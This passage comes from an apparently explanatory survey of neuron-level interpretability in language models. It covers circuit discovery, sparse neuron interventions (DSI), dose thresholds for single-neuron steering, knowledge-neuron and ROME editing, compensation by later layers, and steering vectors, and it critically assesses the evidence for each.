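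A method called RelP closed the gap. It treats the nonlinear parts of the network, such as the attention pattern, as constants when calculating the derivative, which makes the estimate less erratic. It also needs only one backward pass through the network, while Arora and colleagues' version of Integrated Gradients needed ten. They used RelP's simplification only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

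### One neuron for naming a capital

Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to link Dallas to Texas and Texas to its capital. For this question, they found 257 neurons with large estimated effects in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 23 by hand, using automatically generated descriptions, and sorted them into six groups with names such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

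The researchers tested the groups by multiplying their neurons' activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. The test illustrates the groups' roles but is limited evidence for them, because it used a single question and the researchers chose the factor for each group.

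Arora and colleagues tested one "say a capital" neuron more systematically. This neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, has the largest estimated effect in its group. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about state capitals. For most questions, scaling this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

If the model wrongly answers "Texas", it has probably already identified the state in question, and the neuron helps with the last step. The neuron can do this without encoding Austin or Texas. In Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues had removed single neurons from which probes could read facts about people, with very little effect on the answers. Arora and colleagues chose their neuron by its estimated effect on the output, which predicts the result of changing a neuron better than what a probe can read from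 it.

The experiment tests whether the neuron is necessary for the behaviour, not whether it is sufficient, because every question already asked for a capital. Multiplying the neuron's activation is also a poor way to add a behaviour, because an activation of zero stays at zero. To test sufficiency, one could ask the model which state contains Dallas, set the neuron to its usual value for capital questions, and see whether the model answers "Austin".

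### Switching on a task with 64 neurons or fewer

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), a method intended to add a behaviour to a model by changing a few neurons. For example, a prompt containing only the English word "loved" does not indicate that the model should translate it into French. Ten solved examples in the prompt make the task clear. DSI is meant to produce the same effect without any examples.

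A neuron here is one coordinate of an attention head's output at the last word or word fragment of the prompt. The three models they tested have between 69,632 and 147,456 such neurons. The method works as follows:

1. Record the activations on 100 prompts with ten examples and 100 prompts without any. For each neuron $j$, calculate the difference $d_j$ between its two average activations.
2. On the prompts without examples, calculate how quickly the correct answer's logit changes with each neuron's activation. Multiply this derivative by $d_j$ to estimate the effect of adding $d_j$ to the neuron.
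3. Select the $n$ neurons with the largest estimated effects.
4. Add $s_j d_j$ to each selected neuron, starting with $s_j = 1$. Then adjust the factors $s_j$ step by step to make the correct answers more likely. This search can also replace neurons, as long as no more than $n$ are in use.

The last step is necessary because changes to different neurons can strengthen or weaken each other. In an example from Ernst and colleagues, a network copies its input $x$ along two paths and multiplies the copies, so the output is $x^2$. When $x = 1$, adding 1 to the input raises the output from 1 to 4, an effect of 3. Adding 1 to just one copy raises the output from 1 to 2, an effect of 1. Making both changes raises the output to $3 \times 2 = 6$, an effect of 5, although the separate effects sum to 4. The derivatives at the starting point predict a combined effect of only 3.

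Changing pairs of neurons in Llama 3.2 3B for the translation task produced similar interactions. Even among the 16 neurons with the largest estimated effects, some lowered the correct answer's logit. The best strength for the change also varied from neuron to neuron.

DSI was tested on 12 tasks. Six require an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as a translation or the capital of a country. The other six require choosing a word from the prompt, such as the one fruit in a list with two animals. The table gives the average accuracy on new prompts without examples.

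| Intervention | New answer: Llama 3.2 | New answer: Qwen 3 | New answer: Gemma 3 | Word from prompt: Llama 3.2 | Word from prompt: Qwen 3 | Word from prompt: Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 1% | 28% | 3% | 12% |
| Function vector, best layer | 57% | 33% | not tested | 63% | 43% | not tested |
| 64 neurons, steps 1 to 3 only | 66% | 53% | 72% | 73% | 65% | 74% |
| 64 neurons, full method | 89% | 87% | 86% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
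| 2,560 to 4,096 neurons, full method | 90% | 89% | 89% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

A function vector is an average of several attention heads' outputs, added to the residual stream. Full DSI has an advantage over function vectors because it tunes each neuron's strength separately for each task. The version without step 4 is a fairer comparison because it uses one common strength for all 64 neurons, and it also did better than function vectors. Going from 64 neurons to several thousand added at most three percentage points.

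Between 1 and 64 neurons, less than 0.1 per cent of those available, were typically enough to switch on a task. Most tasks took 4 to 32 neurons on Qwen 3. But these neurons only had to indicate which task to perform. The French vocabulary and the names of capitals could be stored anywhere in the model, because the unchanged parts still translated the words and retrieved the facts.

Ernst and colleagues also restricted the method to a single layer, one third of the way through the model. One layer was enough when they changed 64 or more neurons, but with fewer, spreading the changes over several layers worked much better. However, the restricted search had far fewer neurons to choose from, and the unrestricted search mostly selected neurons in the middle and later layers. A single later layer might therefore have worked well with fewer than 64 neurons.

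### What success with attention-head neurons means

Unlike MLP neurons, these neurons don't each pass through a separate nonlinearity. A head takes a weighted average of value vectors, one per position in the text, and a matrix maps the result to the residual stream. That matrix could undo any rotation of the value vectors, so the head's axes are as arbitrary as those of the rotated layers in the argument about TCAV.

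A few neurons may be enough even if the task has a fully distributed encoding. Suppose a head has 128 coordinates, as in Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, and the useful direction is spread evenly over all of them. Each coordinate then contributes $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.088, to that direction. Moving the activations by 1 along it with a single coordinate would take a push of 11.3, and nearly all of the movement would be at right angles to the useful direction. With 16 coordinates, each needs a push of only 0.71. The total movement is then 2.8, with components of 1 along the useful direction and 2.6 at right angles to it.

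Changing the 16 neurons switches on the task if the sideways movement has little effect on later layers, even though the other 112 neurons carry the direction just as strongly. DSI can also choose coordinates whose sideways movement does little harm. Its success is good evidence that small sets of neurons are enough to switch on a task, but weak evidence that the task is stored in them.

A direct test would be to rotate every head at random, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and run DSI again. If DSI then needed more neurons, the original axes would be special after all. Training with Adam might make them special, as it seems to do for some axes in the residual stream.

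### Steering longer texts

Besides the one-word task of naming a capital, Ernst and colleagues applied DSI to AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a method can bring a concept into longer answers without making those answers worse. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B on 500 concepts each, ranging from references to food to uses of the word "show". For each concept, DSI learned from 72 texts that contain it and 72 that do not, and then changed the selected neurons throughout the answer.

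A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, adherence to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which a low grade pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Grades of 2, 2 and 0.5, for example, give a score of 1 rather than 1.5. If any grade is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept in meaningless text.

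When DSI could change as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates (2,304 in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger one), it performed about as well as recent dense methods, which change a whole layer with a steering vector. Scores were similar with 1,024 neurons. They fell with smaller sets, though Ernst and colleagues describe even the 64-neuron results as on par with dense baselines. Bringing a concept into free text without losing quality therefore took many more neurons than switching on a one-word task.

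Some of the selected neurons were not specific to one concept. Ernst and colleagues examined 150 concepts that DSI had successfully added to the 9B model, using a set of 256 neurons for each, and found 81 neurons that belonged to more than 80 per cent of the sets. On average, these shared neurons made up at least a quarter of each set. They may make the model more responsive to steering in general.

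The rest of each set did reflect the concept to some extent. When Ernst and colleagues grouped the concepts by how many neurons they shared, most groups made sense, such as one that combined musical instruments, food and social gatherings. This doesn't settle whether individual neurons are special, because related concepts probably have similar directions, and similar directions have their largest components on the same coordinates however we rotate the axes.

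### How far to push one neuron

Changing one neuron's activation can leave a language model's behaviour the same, while changing another's by the same amount can turn the output into gibberish. Liu (2026) proposes a rule for predicting which will happen in *Leverage Is Not Reach*. The paper is a single-author preprint from the security company Palo Alto Networks, and its claims need independent replication.

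A neuron here is an MLP activation. Raising it adds a multiple of a fixed vector $v$ to the residual stream $r$, and this multiple is the dose $t$. The next layers normalise the residual stream, which removes its length and leaves its direction. What matters is therefore how far the dose turns the stream towards $v$. For most neurons, $v$ is nearly perpendicular to $r$, so $r$ and $tv$ form two sides of a right triangle. The ratio of their lengths is

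$$g = \frac{t\,\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

and the cosine of the angle between the new stream and $v$ is

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1 + g^2}}$$

The alignment is 0 without a dose and approaches 1 as the dose grows. According to Liu, the behaviour flips at one value of the alignment, the trigger, and the output collapses into repetition or nonsense at another, the collapse point. The neuron controls the behaviour only if the alignment reaches the trigger before the collapse point. The collapse point depends on a coefficient, the value of $g$ at which the output breaks down.

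Suppose $\lVert r \rVert = 100$, $\lVert v \rVert = 2$ and the trigger is an alignment of 0.3. Reaching it requires $g = 0.3/\sqrt{1 - 0.3^2} = 0.314$, which is a dose of 15.7. With a collapse coefficient of 1.5, the output doesn't collapse until the dose reaches 75, but with a coefficient of 0.31 it collapses at 15.5, slightly below the dose needed to flip the behaviour.

| Dose | $g$ | Alignment | Collapse coefficient 1.5 | Collapse coefficient 0.31 |
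|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | No change | No change |
| 15.7 | 0.31 | 0.30 | Behaviour flips | Output has collapsed |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | Behaviour stays flipped | Output has collapsed |
| 75 | 1.50 | 0.83 | Output collapses | Output has collapsed |

A second neuron whose vector is twice as long produces each effect in the table at half the dose, which follows from the geometry alone. At a dose of 50, the first neuron controls the behaviour, while the second has already ruined the output. In practice, a researcher who tests all neurons at one fixed dose could therefore wrongly conclude that the second neuron is useless.

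Liu measured the collapse coefficient on 24 random neurons in each of several models. It averaged between 1.37 and 1.65 in five Qwen and Llama models, but only 0.31 in Gemma 3 4B, where a single dimension accounts for almost all of the residual stream's length. Within each of these six models, the predicted scale explained between 40 and 97 per cent of the variation in collapse doses.

Liu acknowledges that the rule is almost a definition, since coherent control just means that the behaviour flips before the output collapses. The rule can predict control only if one can estimate both thresholds in advance. A formula gives a rough estimate of the collapse point from the model's weights and one run on ordinary text. There is no such formula for the point where the behaviour flips, which Liu estimates from the type of behaviour.

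To test the rule, Liu predicted whether each of 15 new neurons could control its associated behaviour, and then dosed them. The predictions were right for 11 neurons. Ten of the 15 could control their behaviour, so guessing "yes" every time would have been right for 10. One extra correct answer is no real evidence that the rule can make these yes-or-no predictions, and Liu puts more weight on the predicted collapse points, which were off by an average of 0.14 on the alignment scale. All 15 neurons were related to safety behaviour, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds. The criterion for refuting the rule is also lenient, because a neuron that doesn't respond at any coherent dose doesn't count as a violation.

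### Neurons that switch language or arithmetic

Two cases are more convincing than the general rule, because it is easy to check whether the behaviour changed. In Qwen3-4B, pushing neuron 347 in layer 25 makes the model answer English prompts in Chinese. The switch happens at an alignment of 0.32, and the output collapses at 0.84. The dose at collapse is more than four times the dose at the switch, which leaves a wide margin between them. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing neuron 13312 in layer 19 makes the model multiply when the prompt asks it to add. This change begins at an alignment between 0.3 and 0.4, and the output again collapses at 0.84.

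For each of these neurons, Liu tested ten random neurons from the same layer that needed about the same dose to reach a given alignment. None switched the language or the operation, and the model went on producing fluent English or correct sums. The effects therefore depend on the particular neuron rather than on disturbing the layer in general. The language neuron also switched the language on every prompt that told the model to answer only in English.

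The two neurons act at different speeds. The language switched with the first word fragment the model produced, but the product didn't appear until the eighth, even with larger doses. When Liu removed the dose partway through, the model usually stopped multiplying but kept writing Chinese, because the text it had already written was in Chinese. Given a Chinese opening and no dose, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts.

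These doses are large because even the selected neurons normally leave the alignment close to 0, with few exceptions. An alignment of 0.3 therefore requires an activation far beyond the usual range. Concept injection in the train networks used ordinary activations, which is a stricter test of whether the neurons carry the concept. Liu's results show that one neuron can be enough to switch a behaviour if we change its activation enough, but in normal use the model's output language may depend on many other neurons.

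Some architectures prevent even this. Gemma 3, for example, normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. For the four Gemma neurons Liu tested, no activation raised the alignment above 0.19, but adding the same vector directly to the stream could raise it to about 0.9. DSI still worked on Gemma 3, but it changed several neurons at once, in the attention heads rather than the MLPs.

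Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use "language neuron" in a different sense, for a feature of an autoencoder trained on the residual stream. Changing one feature therefore moves the stream along a whole direction. They try to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of LLaMA-3 8B, and consider edits to raw neurons unreliable because one unit may encode language, topic and style together. This objection is most persuasive for the coordinates of the residual stream, which have no nonlinearity of their own. It doesn't hold for Liu's MLP neuron, at least for the choice between English and Chinese.

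### When gradients rank the wrong neurons

Liu also found that neither neuron would have stood out in a ranking by gradient, which measures how quickly the next word's logits change when the push begins. The language neuron ranked in the bottom few per cent, and the arithmetic neuron ranked last in a pool of 61. As with TCAV, this is because the gradient describes only the effect of a very small step.

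Suppose the model's preference for Chinese over English is $-1 + 12x^2$ when we push one neuron to alignment $x$, and $-1 + x$ when we push another. At $x = 0$, the first neuron has a gradient of 0 and the second a gradient of 1, so a gradient ranking ranks the second neuron higher. But the first neuron switches the language at an alignment of 0.29. The second would need an alignment of 1, which no finite dose can reach, and the output would collapse long before that.

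Liu's explanation is that such neurons write in directions that have little immediate effect on the output but that later layers amplify once the push is large enough. This fits the language neuron better than the arithmetic one, which Liu describes as a partial exception because its vector points towards the new behaviour. The gradient may miss the arithmetic neuron simply because it is calculated for the next word fragment, while the neuron's effect appears only at the eighth. Ranking neurons by curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, didn't solve the problem either. In a scan of 200 neurons, it picked out some that had no effect.

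These results concern one simple kind of gradient, and Liu doesn't extend the claim to Integrated Gradients or to gradients over longer outputs. Arora and colleagues also ranked neurons using derivatives, but found a circuit with nearly perfect faithfulness. They were looking for neurons that the model already uses for a behaviour, at their ordinary activations, where a derivative is more likely to be accurate. Liu needed neurons that could force a behaviour the model would not otherwise produce, which takes a much larger change in activation.

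Other methods don't use gradients. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) rank MLP neurons in models that process both images and text. They calculate how strongly the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream favours the correct answer, and how much this contribution falls when they disable the attention heads most important to the task. They report that this finds critical neurons better than existing methods on four tasks. But the calculation compares the neuron's vector directly with the words of the answer, so it could miss a neuron that affects the answer through later layers.

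A simpler procedure was enough to find Liu's two neurons. Liu compared neurons' activations on contrasting prompts to list candidates, then changed each candidate's activation by increasing amounts to see which controlled the behaviour.

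## Why changing a few neurons fails for other concepts

Liu found a single neuron that makes a model answer in Chinese, but for many concepts changing a few neurons achieves much less. Other neurons may also encode the concept, or later layers may undo the change. An edit may also affect only one wording of a fact, disturb other concepts, or push in one fixed direction when the concept needs two.

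### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network reads text one byte (roughly one letter) at a time, updates an internal state of 4,096 numbers, called neurons here, and predicts the next byte. One neuron tracked the tone of the text so closely that checking whether its value was above or below a threshold correctly classified 92.30 per cent of film reviews in the IMDB dataset as positive or negative, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons.

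They then held this neuron at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. The reviews were positive at 1 and negative at −1, although some negative ones also contained praise. OpenAI's web page about the work, *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, describes the neuron as a "direct dial" for sentiment.

The other neurons added only 0.58 percentage points, but they may still encode sentiment, because the gain would also be small if they repeated the information in this one neuron. Radford and colleagues' inference that almost everything the network retains about sentiment is in this neuron therefore doesn't follow.

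Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by deleting the neuron and training a new classifier on the rest:

| Dataset | All neurons | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.8% | 91.9% | 88.5% |
| Short film reviews | 87.5% | 87.0% | 84.5% |
| Customer reviews | 91.4% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
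| IMDB | 92.3% | 91.8% | 91.5% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered the score by at most 0.7 points. On the Stanford dataset, most of 1,000 classifiers trained on 100 random neurons each did better than the sentiment neuron. When neurons were deleted in order of weight, largest first, the last hundred or so still matched it.

So the neuron isn't necessary for reading sentiment from the network. Testing whether the neuron is necessary for producing a particular tone would require ablating it while the network generates text.

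Another test suggests that the network's final state mostly reflects the tone of the last few words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every example in the Stanford dataset, the accuracy of a classifier using all neurons fell from 91.8 to 52.2 per cent. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.2 per cent. A classifier that used each neuron's average over the whole text stayed at about 89 per cent. A neuron that tracks the current tone may be useful for steering the next sentence, but it is a less reliable measure of the reviewer's overall opinion.

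### Knowledge neurons

An edit can also change how a model completes a particular sentence without changing what it says elsewhere. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that store facts in BERT. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored its MLP activations, 36,864 in total, by how much each one contributed to the correct answer:

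$$\text{score} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{w})\, d\alpha = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation, $P(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is $w$, and $P'$ is its derivative. The score is therefore how much the probability of the correct answer would drop if this neuron alone were set to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps and kept the neurons that scored highly on most wordings of the same fact.

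This left about four neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Doing the same to neurons chosen for high activations had almost no effect. Some drop is expected because the score favours neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The drop is also relative, so if "Dublin" starts with a probability of 60 per cent, it ends with about 43 per cent and may well remain the model's first choice.

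They also tried to replace facts by editing the weights through which these neurons write to the residual stream, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's first choice for 34.4 per cent of facts, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This is good evidence that the neurons are active when the fact is needed, but weaker evidence that they store it, because the edit itself supplies the new answer.

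Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. BERT had to choose between singular words ("this" or "that") and plural words ("these" or "those") before a noun. The search found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words less likely, such as "both" and "several", which the search hadn't used.

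The edits reversed BERT's preference in at most 5.2 per cent of sentence pairs. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which is correct with singular nouns, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plural ones. So the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together as well as the grammatical rule. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded in 1.7 to 47.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

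Two neurons may be too few. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 to account for verb agreement in Llama. But Niu and colleagues found a similar problem with ROME, which edits a whole weight matrix in one MLP layer. ROME changed the answer to the edited sentence in 96 to 100 per cent of cases in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, but did much worse when they asked about the same fact in other ways.

For example, they edited GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada is Rome, but the model still completed a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling Ottawa the capital of Canada. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

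The reversed sentence is a demanding test, since a model may get a fact right in only one direction even before any edit. But in the Ottawa example, the unedited model got both directions right. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use and not knowledge. Their practical point, that a successful edit has to hold up under other wordings, doesn't depend on what counts as knowledge. They expect that making such edits will require studying the attention layers as well as the MLPs.

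### Later layers that compensate

An ablation can fail even if the researcher has found the right neurons, because a later layer may compensate. Suppose one layer adds 4 points to the logit of the correct answer and a later layer adds 1. If removing the first contribution makes the later layer add 3.5, the logit falls from 5 to 3.5, so the measured effect is only 1.5 points even though the first layer contributed 4.

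In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in a language model recalling facts. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer partly made up for the loss. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely word. If an ablation makes that word less likely, these layers may lower its score less, which would hide part of the damage. The effects appeared even without dropout during training, so they can't simply be a result of learning with missing neurons.

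Compensation differs from the redundancy in the layer with 100 noisy copies, where the spare copies are active all the time. A researcher can tell the two apart by repeating the ablation while holding the later layers at their original values, which prevents compensation but still lets spare copies contribute.

Ablation was also a poor test of Antverg and Belinkov's neuron rankings in M-BERT, because removing the bottom-ranked neurons sometimes worked better than removing the top-ranked ones. When they instead shifted neurons towards another tense or gender, the top-ranked neurons always did better and the bottom-ranked ones had no effect. A likely reason is that a shift gives later layers evidence for a different value, whereas ablation only removes some of the evidence for the old one.

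### Side effects on other concepts

If neurons carry several concepts, as they do in superposition, changing enough of them to affect one concept may damage others. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) try to limit this damage by changing a neuron (here, a coordinate of a layer's output vector) only when its activation is typical of the target concept.

They noticed that a neuron's activations on texts of one class, such as sports news, roughly follow a normal distribution, and that the average differs between classes. For each class they calculate the range

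$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

where $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation on that class and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. To erase the class, they set the neuron to zero only if its activation falls within this range. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on sports and 5 on business, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. The range for sports is 1 to 3, so the neuron goes to zero on most sports texts and keeps its value on business texts.

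The table compares this with setting the same neurons to zero on every text. It shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on the erased class and on the other classes.

| Model and texts | Erased class, always zero | Other classes, always zero | Erased class, range only | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 10.3 | 73.7 | 4.4 |
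| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, news | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, emotions | 79.5 | 69.6 | 79.7 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

The range made little difference to the erased class and reduced the damage to the other classes in every case. In GPT-2 the remaining damage was small, but in Llama the other classes still lost 48 to 66 points. Llama's general ability to predict text also suffered less, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 7.0 to about 8 instead of about 12. In BERT, neither method lowered accuracy on the erased class by more than 29 points.

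Overlapping ranges could explain much of the remaining damage. If two classes have the same standard deviation and their averages are two standard deviations apart, the range for one class contains 69 per cent of the other's activations. The ranges overlap until the averages are five standard deviations apart. Haider and colleagues also changed 30 per cent of the neurons in Llama's layer and half of those in GPT-2's, so small errors on each neuron could add up.

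A gentler version weakens each activation by an amount that depends on its distance from the class average. It kept the loss on other classes below 30 points, and often below 15. These results suggest that range limits help reduce side effects, but they don't show that changing a few neurons can erase a concept.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

Setting neurons to fixed values, or adding a fixed amount to each, suits a concept that is either present or absent. The days of the week don't fit this pattern because language models arrange them in a circle, as Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The researchers also moved the models' representation of the day to different points on the circle during questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The results indicated that the models use the circle to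 calculate the answer.

If the circle has radius 1 and Monday is day 0, day $k$ is at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Monday is then at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), so adding (−0.38, 0.78) turns Monday into Tuesday. But adding the same vector to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle and still closest to Thursday. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation of about 51 degrees, which shifts each day by a different vector.

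Removing one direction doesn't erase the day either. If we set the first coordinate to zero, the second still has a different value for each day: 0, 0.78, 0.97, 0.43, −0.43, −0.97 and −0.78. We have to remove both dimensions to erase the day, and each may involve many neurons.

### Moving a whole layer along a direction

A researcher who doesn't know which neurons carry a concept can change the whole layer with a steering vector. The simplest steering vector, $v$, is the difference between the layer's average activations with and without the concept. To add the concept, she replaces the activations $a$ with $a + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. To remove it, she scales $v$ to length 1, which gives $u$, and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

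$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

For example, let $v = (3, 4)$, so that $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let $a = (2, 1)$. Adding half of $v$ to $a$ gives (3.5, 3). Removing the direction $u$ from $a$ gives (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with $u$ is zero. Both edits change both neurons, and in a real layer they usually change nearly every neuron. Removal also makes the two averages equal, and LEACE achieves this with a smaller change.

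A similar idea appeared earlier in work on word vectors, where adding the difference between "woman" and "man" to "king" gives a vector close to "queen". In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe today's steering vectors as influenced by such analogies.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested adding and removing a direction in the same models. Srivastav recorded the residual stream on 20,000 pairs of sentences in two languages, then used principal component analysis, rather than a difference of averages, to find perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. From the first 150, Srivastav chose the direction that best separates the two languages as the language axis.

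The table shows results for Chinese prompts in Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers. The additions were five times as large as the usual distance between the languages along the axis.

| Intervention | Chinese characters in the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| Language axis added towards English, layer 18 | 0.1% |
| Random direction of the same length added, layer 18 | 86.6% |
| Language axis removed, early or middle layer | about 89% |
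| Language axis removed, layer 24 | 17.6% |

Adding the axis changed the language almost completely. With English prompts, adding it towards Chinese produced 99.4 per cent Chinese characters, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random direction. But removing the axis at an early or middle layer had no effect. So a direction, like a set of neurons, can be sufficient to add a concept without being necessary to keep it.

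Srivastav suggests that the models also encode language in other dimensions. Later layers may also restore the language after it is removed, which would fit with removal working at the last layer, where no later layer can do this. The evidence for removal is weaker than for addition because the random directions were used as controls only for addition. The last layer is also fragile, and steering there often made the models repeat themselves.

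The effect of steering also depended on the layer, the model and the pair of languages. Steering Qwen from English to Chinese worked well at layers 17 to 23, but steering it from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. In the late layers of Llama 3.2 1B, even random directions changed the language to some extent.

One of Srivastav's printed examples does not support the reported finding that steering preserves meaning. When asked about Bob Dylan in Chinese, the model correctly generated that he had won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. After steering towards English at layer 18, it generated that he had never won the prize. One example doesn't show how common such changes are, but measuring the share of characters in the right language wouldn't detect them.

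Removing a direction has had clearer effects for sentiment, although the results depend on what researchers measure. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a direction from negative to positive emotion lowered a probe's accuracy by 5 to 37 points in three language models, while removing random directions had almost no effect. But the probe was trained on the unaltered activations, so its accuracy can fall even if the model never uses that direction.

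*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) measured which of two answer words the model preferred. Removing a seven-dimensional emotion space lowered the score on tweets by 9.3 points in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 9.7 points in one with 3 billion. Removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than one point. The emotion space overlaps a good deal with ordinary sentiment directions, so the drop doesn't show that the models use emotions specifically, rather than general sentiment.

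The location of the edit also matters. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that removing a sentiment direction from every word at every layer of Pythia-2.8b lowered its accuracy on reviews by 38 points, to 62 per cent. Removing the direction only at the commas lowered it by 18 points. Editing only the emotional words would therefore have missed the information that the model had gathered at the punctuation.

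### Directions that work but are normally unused

The researchers found the Pythia direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that exchanging it between inputs changes the output. Exchanging a direction, or patching it, means replacing the part of one input's activations that lies along it with the corresponding part from another input. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that patching a direction can change the output even when the model normally relies on something else.

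Suppose a layer has three neurons. The first and third are 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and the second is always 0. The output is

$$y = 2x_2 + x_3$$

so on ordinary inputs only the third neuron determines it. We take an input without the concept and patch in activations from one with it:

| What we patch | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
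| Neuron 1 | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 completely | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Only the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the diagonal direction has exactly the same effect on the output as patching the neuron the network actually uses. This happens because neuron 1 varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output, while neuron 2 affects the output but doesn't normally vary. The patch uses the difference in neuron 1 to change neuron 2. Patching both neurons completely has no effect, which is one warning sign.

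Makelov and colleagues found such cases in real language models, including in the recall of facts. They also connect these cases to single-direction edits of facts, like ROME's. This connection could explain why an edit can succeed in a layer where the model doesn't store the fact. They don't reject patching in general, and they describe a case in which it finds the right direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

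The first objection is a good reason not to reject a direction merely because part of it has no effect on the output, since later layers don't use some part of almost any direction. But the problem remains in the three-neuron example because the part that does affect the output never varies on ordinary inputs. A researcher can check for this by measuring whether that part changes with the concept when nobody intervenes. If it doesn't, the direction may still be useful for steering, but it isn't evidence of how the model normally represents the concept.
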